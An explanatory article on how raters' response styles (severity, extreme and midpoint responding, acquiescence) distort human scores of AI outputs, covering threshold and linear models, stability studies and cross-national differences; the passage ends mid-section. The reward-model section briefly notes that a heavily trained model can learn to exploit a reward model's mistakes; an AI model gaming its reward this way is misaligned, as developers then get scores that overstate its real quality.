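# Rater response styles and polarized scores in human ratings of AI systems

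## Why can two careful raters give the same answer different scores?

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge how good their systems are. A rater reads a chatbot's answer or listens to a clip of processed speech and gives a verdict, often as a number from 1 to 5. Researchers then average these numbers over many raters and answers. The average makes sense only if a 4 from one rater means roughly the same as a 4 from another, and often it doesn't. One careful rater gives a 5 only to an answer that could hardly be better, while another, just as careful, gives a 5 to any answer without mistakes. Survey researchers use the term "response style" for a person's tendency to use a rating scale in a certain way, regardless of what they are rating.

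### What the scores are for

The simplest use of human ratings is to compare systems. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) calls human evaluation the gold standard for many text-generation tasks, including translation and summarisation. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (Akrami and Gamper, 2022) describes the standard procedure for speech, in which listeners score a clip from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent") and several ratings are averaged to give the clip's mean opinion score.

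Human judgments also shape the systems themselves, through a reward model. This is usually a language model that developers have retrained to produce a single number, a score for an answer to a given prompt, instead of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train the reward model on a large collection of these picks, then train a second model, the one people will use, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the second model close to its starting point, because under heavy training it can otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If raters' habits affect the picks, they can also affect the second model.

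The Bradley-Terry model links picks to numbers. It gives each answer a quality value r and turns the difference between two values into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other: $P(A \text{ over } B) = 1/(1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$. Equal values give 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two units gives 88%. Training looks for the values that make the observed picks most probable. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding the same constant to every value leaves the probabilities unchanged. Pairwise data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

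A third use of human scores is to evaluate automatic judges, which are much cheaper than human raters. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more as of 2026, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures how far each automatic judge's essay scores lie from the human scores for the same essays. *Rating the Raters* (2026) first builds a scale from human ratings and then places language models on it. A judge can correlate perfectly with the human raters while scoring every essay a full point lower, so correlation alone does not measure severity, which is how far a rater's scores lie below those of other raters for the same work.

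### The common formats

Lambert gives a typical five-point scale for single answers, from 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful) to 1 (incorrect or unhelpful). Researchers also use scales of six, seven or ten points, and some ask for several scores at once. For HelpSteer2, a public training set described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators scored two answers to each of 10,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A slider, typically from 0 to 100, replaces the separate steps; *Simple Surveys* (2019) uses one to ask how funny an animal GIF is. The coarsest format is the optional thumbs up or thumbs down that users can give answers in chat products.

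The alternative is to show raters two answers and ask which is better. Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots this way, also lets them declare a tie. Many developers ask how strong the preference is, using either a five-point scale from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better" or an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. They often reduce these grades to A or B before training.

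Scores and comparisons are not sharply distinct. A graded comparison, like a rating scale, has endpoints and a middle, and a rater can favour either. Developers also sometimes turn scores into comparisons by pairing the top-scored answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scored one.

### From an impression to a number

Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give a clear version of the standard statistical account of how a rater scores an answer. The rater forms an impression of how good the answer is, which is a point on a continuous line that nobody can observe directly. The impression combines the answer's latent (unobserved) quality, which the score is meant to measure, with error, since the same person might judge the same answer a little more favorably on another day. The line is divided by thresholds, the levels of perceived quality at which the rater moves from one score to the next. A five-point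 scale has four thresholds, and the rater gives the score for the section of the line where the impression falls. Howcroft and Rieser apply the same account to machine-written text, with raters sorting a continuous sense of quality into the scores available on the form.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the thresholds determine how likely each score is:

$$P(\text{score} = k) = \Phi(\tau_k - q) - \Phi(\tau_{k-1} - q)$$

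Here q is the latent quality, $\tau_k$ is the threshold between score k and the next one up, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In a simple example from Bürkner and Vuorre, q is 0 and a score's thresholds lie at −1 and 1, so the chance of that score is 84% minus 16%, or 68%.

The formula allows raters to have different thresholds. The table below shows how four imaginary raters would score the same answer, which is one unit better than average. All four perceive its quality with the same amount of error.

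| Rater | Thresholds | Most likely score | Chance of a 5 | Average over many readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly spaced | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 4 | 31% | 3.9 |
| Severe | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 3 | 7% | 3.0 |
| Favours the endpoints | −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 5 | 66% | 4.3 |
| Favours the middle | −2.5, −1.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 3 | 7% | 3.4 |

The severe rater's thresholds all sit one unit higher than those of the first. The third rater's thresholds are so close together that 2, 3 and 4 have almost no room. This is extreme responding, the response style of choosing the endpoints more often than one's opinions warrant. The fourth rater shows midpoint responding, the same excess at the centre of the scale. (If the form asks for agreement with a statement such as "this answer is helpful", a further style comes in: acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says.)

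The severe rater and the fourth rater are hard to tell apart on this one answer, because both most often give a 3 and have the same small chance of giving a 5. They differ more on a bad answer. On one that is a unit below average in quality, the severe rater's average score falls to 1.4, while the fourth rater's falls only to 2.6. Telling the styles apart therefore requires each person's scores on several answers of different quality.

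### The linear version

Four thresholds per rater is a lot to estimate when each rater has scored only a handful of answers. Many analysts settle for two numbers:

score = offset + stretch × quality + error

The offset is the score a rater gives an answer of average quality, where average quality is set to zero. The stretch is how many scale points the rater uses to express a given difference in quality. Severe raters have a low offset. Raters who favour the endpoints have a large stretch, and those who favour the middle have a small one. Some simpler models give every rater the same stretch. *Calibration with confidence* (2015), for example, models a panel assessor's score as the true value plus the assessor's bias plus an error that averages zero.

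Suppose two raters, Ada and Ben, score three answers on a scale from 1 to 7. They perceive the answers identically and make no errors. Ada has an offset of 5 and a stretch of 1, and Ben has an offset of 3 and a stretch of 2.

| Answer | Quality, as both perceive it | Ada's score | Ben's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Good | +1 | 6 | 5 |

Ada and Ben rank the answers in the same order. *ELQA* (2022), in which raters scored competing answers to questions about English, warns that some raters may give higher scores than others even if everyone agrees on the ranking. This becomes a problem when different people score different answers. Ada gives the poor answer a 4 and Ben gives the average one a 3, so a researcher who sent the first to Ada and the second to Ben would wrongly conclude that the poor answer was better, even though neither rater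 had made a mistake. Adding a fixed bonus to Ben's scores would not fully fix this, because he scores the poor answer three points lower than Ada does but the good one only one point lower.

Quality also has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every quality value while lowering Ada's offset by 1 and Ben's by 2 would leave every score in the table unchanged. A rater's offset and stretch can be interpreted only by comparison with other raters who scored the same or comparable work. Without that comparison, a rater who gives low scores may be severe or may have been given bad answers.

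The straight line is sometimes a poor approximation. Bürkner and Vuorre observe that the step from "completely disagree" to "moderately disagree" may feel much smaller than the step from "moderately disagree" to "moderately agree". *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), which examines how far apart people place neighbouring points on survey scales, cautions that one summary number per person can conceal differences in the shape of their scale use. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider linear models too simple for much real rating. They imagine two reviewers scoring from 0 to 1, where the first reviewer's 0.2 is equivalent to the second's 0.1 and the first's 0.3 is equivalent to the second's 0.9. A straight line through those two points would convert the first reviewer's 0.4 into 1.7, well above the maximum of 1.

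Analysts also differ on where to add the error. The formula above adds it at the end. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) adds it to the rater's perception of quality, before the scoring function applies, which is closer to the threshold picture. In that model, a rater with a large stretch magnifies errors in perception along with real differences in quality.

### What a raw average mixes together

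When most people call ratings noisy, they mean random error, which can come from skipping a sentence or being tired. Random error raises scores as often as it lowers them, but response style affects a given rater's scores in a consistent way.

Scores also vary because people disagree about what is good. One rater may want a short answer and another a thorough one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that people form preference judgments under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may differ. In the linear formula, quality would then need a separate value for each rater. The statistical models that Howcroft and Rieser discuss separate this disagreement from scoring style, with one term for raters who score everything higher or lower and another for raters who systematically prefer system A to system B. It is harder to separate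 the two when a rater gives low scores out of conviction. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), one of three expert raters gave the AI's responses the lowest scores for qualities such as empathy and boundary-setting, but the highest scores for potential harm. The quality scores alone could have come from a strict standard or from a habit of scoring low. The harm scores suggest a strict standard, because a habit of scoring low would have lowered them too.

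The last source is self-selection, the distortion that arises when people choose whether to give a rating. It changes which scores are collected without changing any individual score. Users who are delighted or furious with an answer are more likely to rate it than users who found it adequate. Ratings from volunteers therefore often have a J-shaped distribution, with many top scores, few middling ones and a smaller rise at the bottom.

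### Why more ratings do not remove response style

Collecting more ratings reduces the random error in a rater's average but not the rater's offset, which is the same in every score. If Ben scores a thousand answers, his average becomes very precise, but it still reflects his version of the scale.

As an invented but moderate example, suppose that raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, that the random error in a single score has the same standard deviation, and that all the answers are equally good. Three raters score 100 answers each from one system. Random error then leaves an uncertainty of 0.7/√300, or 0.04 points, in the system's mean. The offsets leave 0.7/√3, or 0.40 points, which is ten times as much. Doubling the number of answers per rater would reduce the uncertainty from random error but not the uncertainty from offsets. Spreading the same 300 ratings over thirty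 raters would reduce the uncertainty from offsets to 0.13 points, provided that the thirty do not share a style.

A researcher who treated the 300 ratings as independent would typically compute a standard error of about 0.05. If three other people rated a second system, a lead of 0.3 points over it would then look reliable, even though it could easily come from the choice of raters. Having the same three people score both systems helps a great deal because their offsets cancel out of the difference, but the effect of their unequal stretches remains.

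A table of means doesn't show any of this, because a 3.8 from lenient raters looks the same as a 3.8 from severe ones. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know who gave each score, and the raters need to have scored some of the same items. Datasets often don't identify the raters. Akrami and Gamper, for example, had more than 400,000 speech clips for training but knew who had rated only 8,190 of them.

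## What is extreme responding, and is it a stable habit?

A rater who gives mostly 1s and 5s may have a habit of using the ends of the scale, or may have seen a lot of terrible and excellent answers. Survey researchers have worked on distinguishing these two explanations since the 1940s. Most of their evidence comes from questionnaires about opinions and shopping, but the distinction also matters for ratings of AI systems, because a rater whose habit lasts for years carries it from one rating project to the next.

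### Counting the answers

Researchers usually measure extreme responding as the share of a person's answers that fall on the endpoints of the scale, and midpoint responding as the share that fall on the midpoint. To measure acquiescence, they can use pairs of statements with opposite meanings and take the share of pairs in which the person agrees with both.

Suppose a user fills in this invented questionnaire about one chatbot answer, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

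| Statement | Score | Reverse | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer was easy to follow | 5 | The answer was hard to follow | 1 |
| The answer was the right length | 4 | The answer was too long or too short | 4 |
| I trust this answer | 5 | I would check this answer before using it | 5 |
| The tone was friendly | 3 | The tone was cold | 2 |

Four of the eight scores are endpoints, so the index of extreme responding is 50%. One score is a 3, so midpoint responding is 12.5%. The user agreed with both statements in two of the four pairs, so acquiescence is also 50%.

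The answers about length contradict each other, but the answers about trust don't, because a sensible person can trust an answer and still want to check it. Weijters (2006), in *Response Styles in Consumer Research*, credits this objection to Rorer, an early critic of the field. Without the pair about trust, the acquiescence index falls to one in three. True reversals are hard to write, and many researchers instead count agreements over a varied set of statements, sometimes giving strong agreement more weight.

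Researchers have also tried more elaborate indices of extreme responding, such as the standard deviation of a person's answers, but these seem to offer little improvement. *A Cross-National Comparison of Extreme Response Style Measures* tested five indices on 6,146 people from 36 countries, and the endpoint count did slightly better than the rest.

Extreme and midpoint responding were almost unrelated in Weijters's data, with a correlation of −0.03 after he accounted for age, sex and education. Some people use both ends and the middle of a five-point scale but skip the steps between, so the scale works like a three-point one. A single number for how widely a rater spreads their scores cannot describe that pattern.

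### Separating habit from opinion

None of these counts separates habit from opinion. All eight statements in the table concern the same chatbot answer, so a user who loved it would have honest reasons to choose the endpoints repeatedly. Repeating the questionnaire a month later wouldn't help, since the user might still love the answer. Rorer raised this problem against the whole field of response-style research in 1965. Researchers had shown only that people answer the same or related questions consistently, and he concluded that response styles were a myth. To refute him, researchers had to find people who favoured the same scale points on unrelated statements.

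Greenleaf (1992), in *Measuring Extreme Response Style*, built an index on that principle. From a broad set of statements, he kept those whose answers were close to uncorrelated. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, which reuses seven of them, lists "I am a homebody" alongside statements about the risks of the stock market and the value of a college education. Strong feelings about staying at home give no reason to expect strong feelings about the stock market. Over many such statements, strong opinions on single topics average out, leaving the person's general tendency to choose the ends of the scale.

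Greenleaf also wanted about the same share of people to give an endpoint answer to each statement. If 90% of people strongly agree with a statement, an endpoint answer to it is very weak evidence that a person habitually picks endpoints.

The index needs many statements because each answer is partly random. Suppose a person has a 22% chance of choosing an endpoint each time, independently of the other answers. The share of endpoint answers over n statements then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.22 \times 0.78 / n}$, which is 16 percentage points for seven statements and 6 for fifty-two.

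Greenleaf tried the method on surveys of large samples of US adults from 1975 and 1987. Extreme responding was stable over the course of a lengthy survey, and its distribution in the population was stable between the two years. But Weijters notes that the data did not allow Greenleaf to follow individuals, so the comparison between years is weaker evidence of a stable habit than it sounds. De Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues, in *Using item response theory to measure extreme response style in marketing research*, later dropped the requirement of equal endpoint shares. They used an item-response model, which estimates a trait of each person together with the properties of each question, and allowed some statements to reveal extreme responding better than others.

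Even with perfectly chosen statements, somebody who really does hold strong opinions about almost everything will score high on Greenleaf's index. Whether this counts as a response style is partly a matter of definition, but it matters a lot for deciding when a correction would erase a real opinion.

A study of faces is closer to AI rating, because its participants scored things that other people had also scored. In *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces*, Suzuki, Tsukamoto and Takahashi (2022) had 286 US residents rate 60 photographs on seven traits, such as trustworthiness, using six-point scales. For each trait, they took the 20 faces with the highest average ratings and the 20 with the lowest, then calculated how far apart each person had placed the two groups, a direct measure of stretch. People with a large gap on one trait tended to have a large gap on the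 others, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.83. Among the 108 people who repeated the task about two months later, the correlation between their overall gaps in the two sessions was 0.80.

In a second sample of 312 people, Suzuki and colleagues measured extreme responding separately and controlled for it. A single common factor still explained 63% of the variance in the gaps, compared with 64% before. People with larger gaps were also better at recognising emotions in faces. Some raters may therefore spread their scores widely partly because they see bigger differences, or believe they do.

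### Splitting an answer into direction and extremity

Greenleaf dealt with the problem by choosing the right questions. Tree-shaped item-response models break up the answer instead. They treat a score on a five-point scale as the result of up to three decisions. The person either takes a side or picks the middle. Someone who takes a side then agrees or disagrees, and finally chooses the strong or the mild version. Each decision has its own probability, which depends on a trait of the person and on the statement. Multiplying along the branches gives the chance of each answer, so that for a 5

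$$P(5) = (1 - P_{\text{middle}}) \times P_{\text{agree}} \times P_{\text{extreme}}$$

Suppose two people both have a 20% chance of picking the middle and, if they take a side, a 70% chance of agreeing. They differ only in the last decision, where one chooses the strong version 25% of the time and the other 75% of the time.

| Chance of the strong version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
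| 25% | 6% | 18% | 20% | 42% | 14% | 3.40 |
| 75% | 18% | 6% | 20% | 14% | 42% | 3.56 |

One person gives endpoint answers 20% of the time and the other 60%, but their averages differ by only 0.16 points. A tree model would give both people the same value for direction and attribute the whole difference to extremity.

There is some evidence that people make these decisions separately. In a dissertation partly on response times, Henninger reports that extreme responding follows a different process from agreeing or choosing the middle, and that people answer faster when the answer fits their response style.

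However, the model cannot distinguish a person who strongly agrees out of conviction from one who does so out of habit, because both take the same branch. If every statement concerns one topic, the extremity trait will reflect strength of opinion as well as response style. Analysts who use the simple tree therefore still need statements on varied topics, as Greenleaf did.

### How long the habit lasts

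Response styles are "largely but not completely consistent" within a single sitting, according to *The individual consistency of acquiescence and extreme response style in self-report questionnaires* (Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert, 2010). The paper compared nine models of how consistent the two styles are from the start of a questionnaire to its end. The best model combined a constant habit with some carry-over from each part to the next.

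Weijters's dissertation has the best design for answering Rorer over longer periods. He surveyed members of a Belgian online panel and got 1,445 complete questionnaires. A year later he surveyed the same people again, and 604 gave usable answers. The first questionnaire used 52 agree-disagree statements drawn at random from different marketing scales, and the second used 112 drawn independently from a wider collection. The statements within each questionnaire were close to unrelated, with average correlations of 0.07 and 0.13. A person who favoured the endpoints in both years could hardly have done so by repeating the same opinions.

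After adjustment for measurement noise, a lasting component accounted for 58% of the variation in extreme responding, 57% in midpoint responding and 49% in acquiescence. If that share is the same in both years, it equals the correlation between people's underlying levels in the two years. People one standard deviation above the mean in extreme responding would then average 0.58 standard deviations above it a year later. Styles in the first year did not predict who dropped out, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the result. *The Stability of Individual Response Styles* (Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert, 2010) describes the same design and also finds an important stable component.

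The habit seems to fade little after that. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016) used randomly drawn sets of questions from a German panel and found that lasting traits explained between 49% and 59% of the variation on average. If people's styles drifted steadily, they should have been much less consistent over eight years than over one. The samples and models differ, but plausibly about half of a person's style on a given day is lasting and the rest depends on the occasion.

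*Testing the stability of an acquiescence style factor* followed respondents to the Belgian Election Study from 1995 to 1999. In their review *Response Styles in Survey Research*, Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas count it as evidence that acquiescence is stable too. Both waves covered the same two topics, perceived ethnic threat and distrust in politics, but the questionnaires balanced statements against their reverses, which helps to separate a habit of agreeing from agreement with the content.

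But when researchers applied a tree model to three scales in one questionnaire, on social media, climate change and medical marijuana, neither extreme nor midpoint responding was stable from one scale to the next. This may partly reflect the blind spot described above, since each scale covered one topic and many people feel strongly about climate change but not about social media. Even so, a team that estimates a rater's style on coding answers should check that estimate again before applying it to medical ones.

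A response habit that carries across topics can create correlations between answers to unrelated questions. Baumgartner and Steenkamp, in *Response styles in marketing research*, studied large, representative samples of consumers from 11 European Union countries. In the results that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas quote from the study, controlling for response styles reduced the correlation between health consciousness and ethnocentrism, which have no obvious connection, from 0.28 to 0.02. The correlation between health consciousness and quality consciousness, where a real link is more plausible, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The same could happen wherever one annotator scores an answer on several qualities, as in HelpSteer2. Some of the correlation between helpfulness and coherence, for example, might come from the annotator rather than the answers.

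### Who does it, and on which scales

Age and education have the best-documented links with extreme responding, although even these are disputed. In Weijters's Belgian sample, older people and people with less schooling used both the endpoints and the midpoint more. He estimated that a person with six years of education chooses endpoints 10.8 percentage points more often than one with eighteen, and the midpoint 9.6 points more often. Between the ages of 20 and 70, the expected share of endpoint answers rises by 13 points. These differences between people far apart in age or schooling are large, but age, education and sex together explained only 9.5% of the lasting variation in extreme responding.

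Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas found that extreme responding increases with age in several other studies, decreases in some and does not change in others. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas suggest that the relationship may be U-shaped, as De Jong and colleagues found, with the young and the old both more extreme than the middle-aged. Extreme responding would then rise with age in a sample with many old people and fall in one with many young people. Most studies link less education to more extreme responding, but two in the review found no effect. Results for gender are inconsistent, with some studies finding more extreme responding among women and others among men. In cross-cultural studies, country appears to matter more than age, education or gender.

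Studies have linked extreme responding to extraversion, conscientiousness, decisiveness and a dislike of ambiguity. Most of them measured personality with rating scales, which is circular because people who like endpoints will choose endpoints on those scales too. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas give more credit to a study by Cabooter, who measured personality without rating scales. She found more extreme responding among people who focus on achieving gains and more midpoint responding among people who focus on avoiding losses. In *Different styles, different times*, Henninger and Plieninger (2020) take the inconsistent results on personality and circumstances as a sign that researchers know little about the psychology behind response styles.

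The format of the scale also matters, and developers can choose it, unlike a rater's age. In one experiment that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas review, extreme responding fell as the number of scale points rose from four to seven. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because someone who used every point equally often would give 50% endpoint answers on a four-point scale and 29% on a seven-point scale. Endpoint shares from scales of different lengths are therefore not comparable. Other researchers compared scales of five to eleven points and saw no change in extreme responding, but midpoint responding appeared once the scale had nine or more points.

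Labels may explain some of the disagreement. In the experiment with four- to seven-point scales, labelling every point produced less extreme responding than labelling only the ends. It also produced more agreement overall, as did adding a neutral point. The experimenters recommended labelling every point of a five- or seven-point scale for reporting averages or percentages, because the labels make the scores easier to interpret. For studying how variables relate to each other, they preferred labelling only the endpoints, because people's answers then fit linear models better.

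### What near-linear scale use leaves open

This might seem to conflict with *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, which found that most people treat neighbouring points on a scale as roughly equal steps. In the 2026 version, Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in the US and the UK to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Respondents then saw a line with a slider for each score. The two end sliders were fixed, and respondents arranged the others so that the distances matched how they had understood the scale. The movable sliders started in random positions, and respondents had to spend at least a minute on the task.

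Kaiser and Lepinteur summarised each person's arrangement in one number:

$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{largest standard deviation possible}}$$

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole line. Among the 883 people who passed attention and comprehension checks, it averaged 0.174, after adjustments for low effort and for the roughly 36% who said they had meant the gaps to be equal. Roughly another third had values below 0.2, and very few had values above 0.5. Sliders left in random positions would average about 0.3, so 0.174 is not negligible, but other methods gave similar or lower figures. For example, when people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in actual units, C was about 0.14. Age, education and other personal characteristics explained less than 6% of the differences in C between people, and the two economists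 call those differences largely idiosyncratic.

These results are good evidence that the steps on a typical person's scale do not differ wildly in size. They do not rule out differences between people in severity or stretch, because the calculation removes both. Ada and Ben, for example, perceived three answers identically but scored them differently on a scale from 1 to 7. Ada's scale runs from a quality of −4 to a quality of +2, in steps of one unit. Ben's runs from −1 to +2, in steps of half a unit. When both scales are converted to have the same endpoints, each has six equal steps and a C of exactly 0. Yet Ada gave the poor answer a 4 and Ben gave it a 1. Kaiser and Lepinteur deliberately treat comparability between people as a separate concern. They note that other researchers study stretching and compression of the scale while assuming that people use it linearly.

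The imaginary rater who favoured the endpoints would also pass, because that rater's thresholds (−0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6) are evenly spaced. The rater who favoured the middle would fail, because those thresholds are 1, 3 and 1 units apart, which gives a C of 0.40. The slider results therefore suggest that such a strong midpoint habit is unusual, at least when people judge their own lives, but they can't show how common extreme responding is when it stretches the scale evenly.

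A response style can be idiosyncratic and still be stable. Kaiser and Lepinteur use the word "idiosyncratic" because personal characteristics barely predict how someone spaces the scale. Weijters found much the same for extreme responding, even though more than half of the variation in it persisted for a year. A rater's age and education are therefore a poor substitute for a batch of their scores when judging their response style.

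## Do people in different countries use rating scales differently?

On average they do, but the differences between countries are much smaller than the differences between people within each country. The country differences still matter for AI ratings because researchers often compare average scores from different countries, and recruiting more raters in each country does not remove a habit those raters share.

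### What the surveys found

*Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) analysed questionnaires from 5,162 high school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The students answered 57 questions about school, their abilities and their values on seven-point scales. Their average use of the midpoint and the endpoints, converted to percentages, was as follows:

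| Students | Midpoint answers | Endpoint answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan (944) | 30% | 23% |
| Taiwan (1,357) | 26% | 22% |
| Canada (687) | 22% | 23% |
| United States (2,174) | 21% | 26% |

Both East Asian groups chose the midpoint more often than both North American groups. But only the US students stood out in how often they chose the endpoints, and the Canadians chose them at almost the same rate as the Japanese.

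Chen and colleagues then checked whether these habits explained the differences between the groups' average answers. They merged the seven scale points into three, which removes the distinction between mild and strong answers, and then dropped the midpoint answers as well. Japanese and US students differed significantly on 47 of the 57 questions before the changes, on 46 after the first and on 47 after the second. Between Canada and the US, where the original differences were smaller, the number of significant differences fell from 27 to 16. Merging scale points discards information, so some of that drop may not be due to response style. Still, response style seems most likely to mislead when the true difference is small.

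*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarises a survey of 26 countries, which also found that respondents in Japan chose the midpoint more often than those in any other country. Respondents in China and Hong Kong often chose the midpoint and rarely chose the endpoints, while those in Malaysia and India did nearly the reverse, so "Asian" is not a useful category here. Respondents in Southern Europe and most of Latin America agreed with statements more readily than those in Northern and Western Europe.

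Researchers agree less about which features of a culture go with which style. Johnson and colleagues (2005) found more extreme responding in countries with high power distance (acceptance of unequal power) and high masculinity (an emphasis on competition and success). Harzing's survey also linked power distance to extreme responding, at least at the agreeing end. But acquiescence rose with both power distance and uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity) in Harzing's survey, and fell with both in the Johnson study. Both studies found less acquiescence in individualist countries.

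Individualism is less consistently linked to extreme responding. Harzing associates collectivism with strong agreement, but *Individual and culture‐level components of survey response styles* (2016), which covers 55 cultural groups in 33 nations, found the most extreme responding in cultures that favour self-reliance.

Some of these conflicts may come from differences in question format. In the same 33-nation study, which kinds of people and cultures acquiesced most depended on whether respondents rated their agreement with statements or compared themselves with portraits of other people. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that national differences in response style were not stable across question formats. The way people in a country answer agree-disagree questions is therefore weak evidence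 of how raters there would score a chatbot's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

### Competing explanations

One possible explanation is that norms about giving strong answers differ between countries. People who learned to value modesty may avoid the endpoints, while people who see a strong answer as a sign of sincerity may choose them. Chen and colleagues suggest that Confucian ideals of moderation may play a role. In support, they found that students who endorsed individualism used the endpoints more, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.24 in Japan, Taiwan and the US. Translation differences can't explain the correlations within each country, because all the students there answered the same version. But the correlations are partly circular, like many of the personality findings, because the students also rated their individualism on seven-point scales.

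The effect of language is easier to isolate, because the same people can answer the same questionnaire in two languages. *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* (Harzing, 2004) reviews five studies that tested bilingual people this way. Two found that the language changed the answers, and three found no difference. People may remember their first answers and repeat them, which would hide a real effect.

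To avoid this, Harzing gave each student only one version. Her collaborators in 14 countries distributed English and native-language questionnaires as randomly as they could to business students. She looked at topics on which students answering in their own language differed from British students. The two language versions produced different averages in 25 of 51 comparisons on cultural values, but in only 5 of 21 on reasons for choosing a course.

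This shows that language can change the values people report. It doesn't show a change in response style, because Harzing first applied z-score standardization, which subtracts a person's mean from each of their scores and divides by their standard deviation, removing most differences in severity and stretch. The later 26-country survey did examine style, and found that people gave more middle answers and fewer extreme ones in English than in their native language. People with better English gave more extreme answers. A rater who is unsure what an English question means may reasonably choose a 3, and an AI developer who uses English forms everywhere could mistake that uncertainty for a national response style.

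Translated labels can cause a similar problem. If the translated phrase for "strongly agree" is more forceful than the original, respondents need a stronger opinion to choose it, and the whole country will appear moderate. Comparing two language versions of a form cannot separate this effect from other effects of language. To isolate it, researchers would have to vary the labels within one language.

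People may also compare themselves with their own group, so a fairly tidy person among very tidy colleagues may give herself a low score for tidiness. Such comparisons could help explain some odd national rankings of conscientiousness, a personality trait that includes being orderly and responsible, but so could response style. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* measured style by having respondents rate the same 30 hypothetical people. The samples differed clearly in how often they chose the extremes and the midpoint of the scale, and correcting for both styles changed the ranking of the samples. In a study of political efficacy, a correction based on fixed examples reversed the order of China and Mexico. Neither extreme nor midpoint responding captures a difference in standards, however, so the conscientiousness correction may not remove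 the effect of people comparing themselves with their own group.

*Response styles in factual items* (He and van de Vijver, 2016) provides evidence that differences of opinion do not fully explain why people in different countries give different ratings. The study found a general response style in answers to factual questions, with national differences similar to those in earlier data on attitudes. Differences of opinion would not obviously produce similar patterns in answers to factual and attitude questions.

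Some disagreements about AI answers are clearly real, though. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), raters from five Arab regions scored the cultural appropriateness of AI answers from 1 to 5. The 50 cases with the most disagreement, out of 9,738, each received both a 1 and a 5, and the raters' written reasons were mostly coherent. Many raters disagreed about whether a good answer should take an explicit Arab-Islamic stance or give an even-handed account. These cases show that a score of 1 or 5 can be a considered judgment, but because they were selected for disagreement, they don't show how common such disagreements are.

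### What measurement invariance means

Measurement invariance means that the same quality produces the same expected score in every group. In the linear model from earlier, where a score is an offset plus a stretch times quality, this requires all groups to have the same offset and stretch.

Suppose raters in countries A and B perceive quality identically and have an offset of 3, but their stretch is 1 in country A and 0.5 in country B.

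| Answer | Quality | Expected score in A | Expected score in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | −1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Good | +1 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Country B's raters look lenient on poor answers and severe on good ones, so a comparison of the two countries' average ratings would depend on which answers the researcher included.

Researchers usually test whether groups use a scale the same way (measurement invariance) on questionnaires with several statements about the same trait. They first check that the statements form the same clusters in each group (configural invariance). They then require a given change in the trait to change the answer to each statement by the same amount in every group (metric invariance). Finally, they require people with the same level of the trait to give the same average answer to each statement, whatever their group (scalar invariance).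 If the statistical model fits much worse after one of these steps, the groups probably use at least some statements differently. Without scalar invariance, group averages could differ even if the groups have the same average level of the trait.

A gap can be real even if the test fails. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng, 2026) examined a US questionnaire on which Black respondents score higher than White respondents. The two groups had different thresholds for some questions. When Zheng used questions that worked alike in both groups as a common reference and let the others differ, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

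A severe or lenient group can pass the test. The test compares statements with each other, so it can detect that one group scores a particular statement unusually high. But if a group scores every statement higher or lower by about the same amount, the shift will appear in the model as a real difference in quality.

### Tests with raters of AI systems

This limitation affects a comparison of Chinese-speaking and English-speaking raters in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Each of 400 participants watched one of four videos of an interactive system. Two of the systems were designed to seem empathic and two were not. Participants then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate ten statements, such as "The system understood my needs". The Chinese translation passed all three invariance tests, although one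 measure of fit was slightly outside the usual limit.

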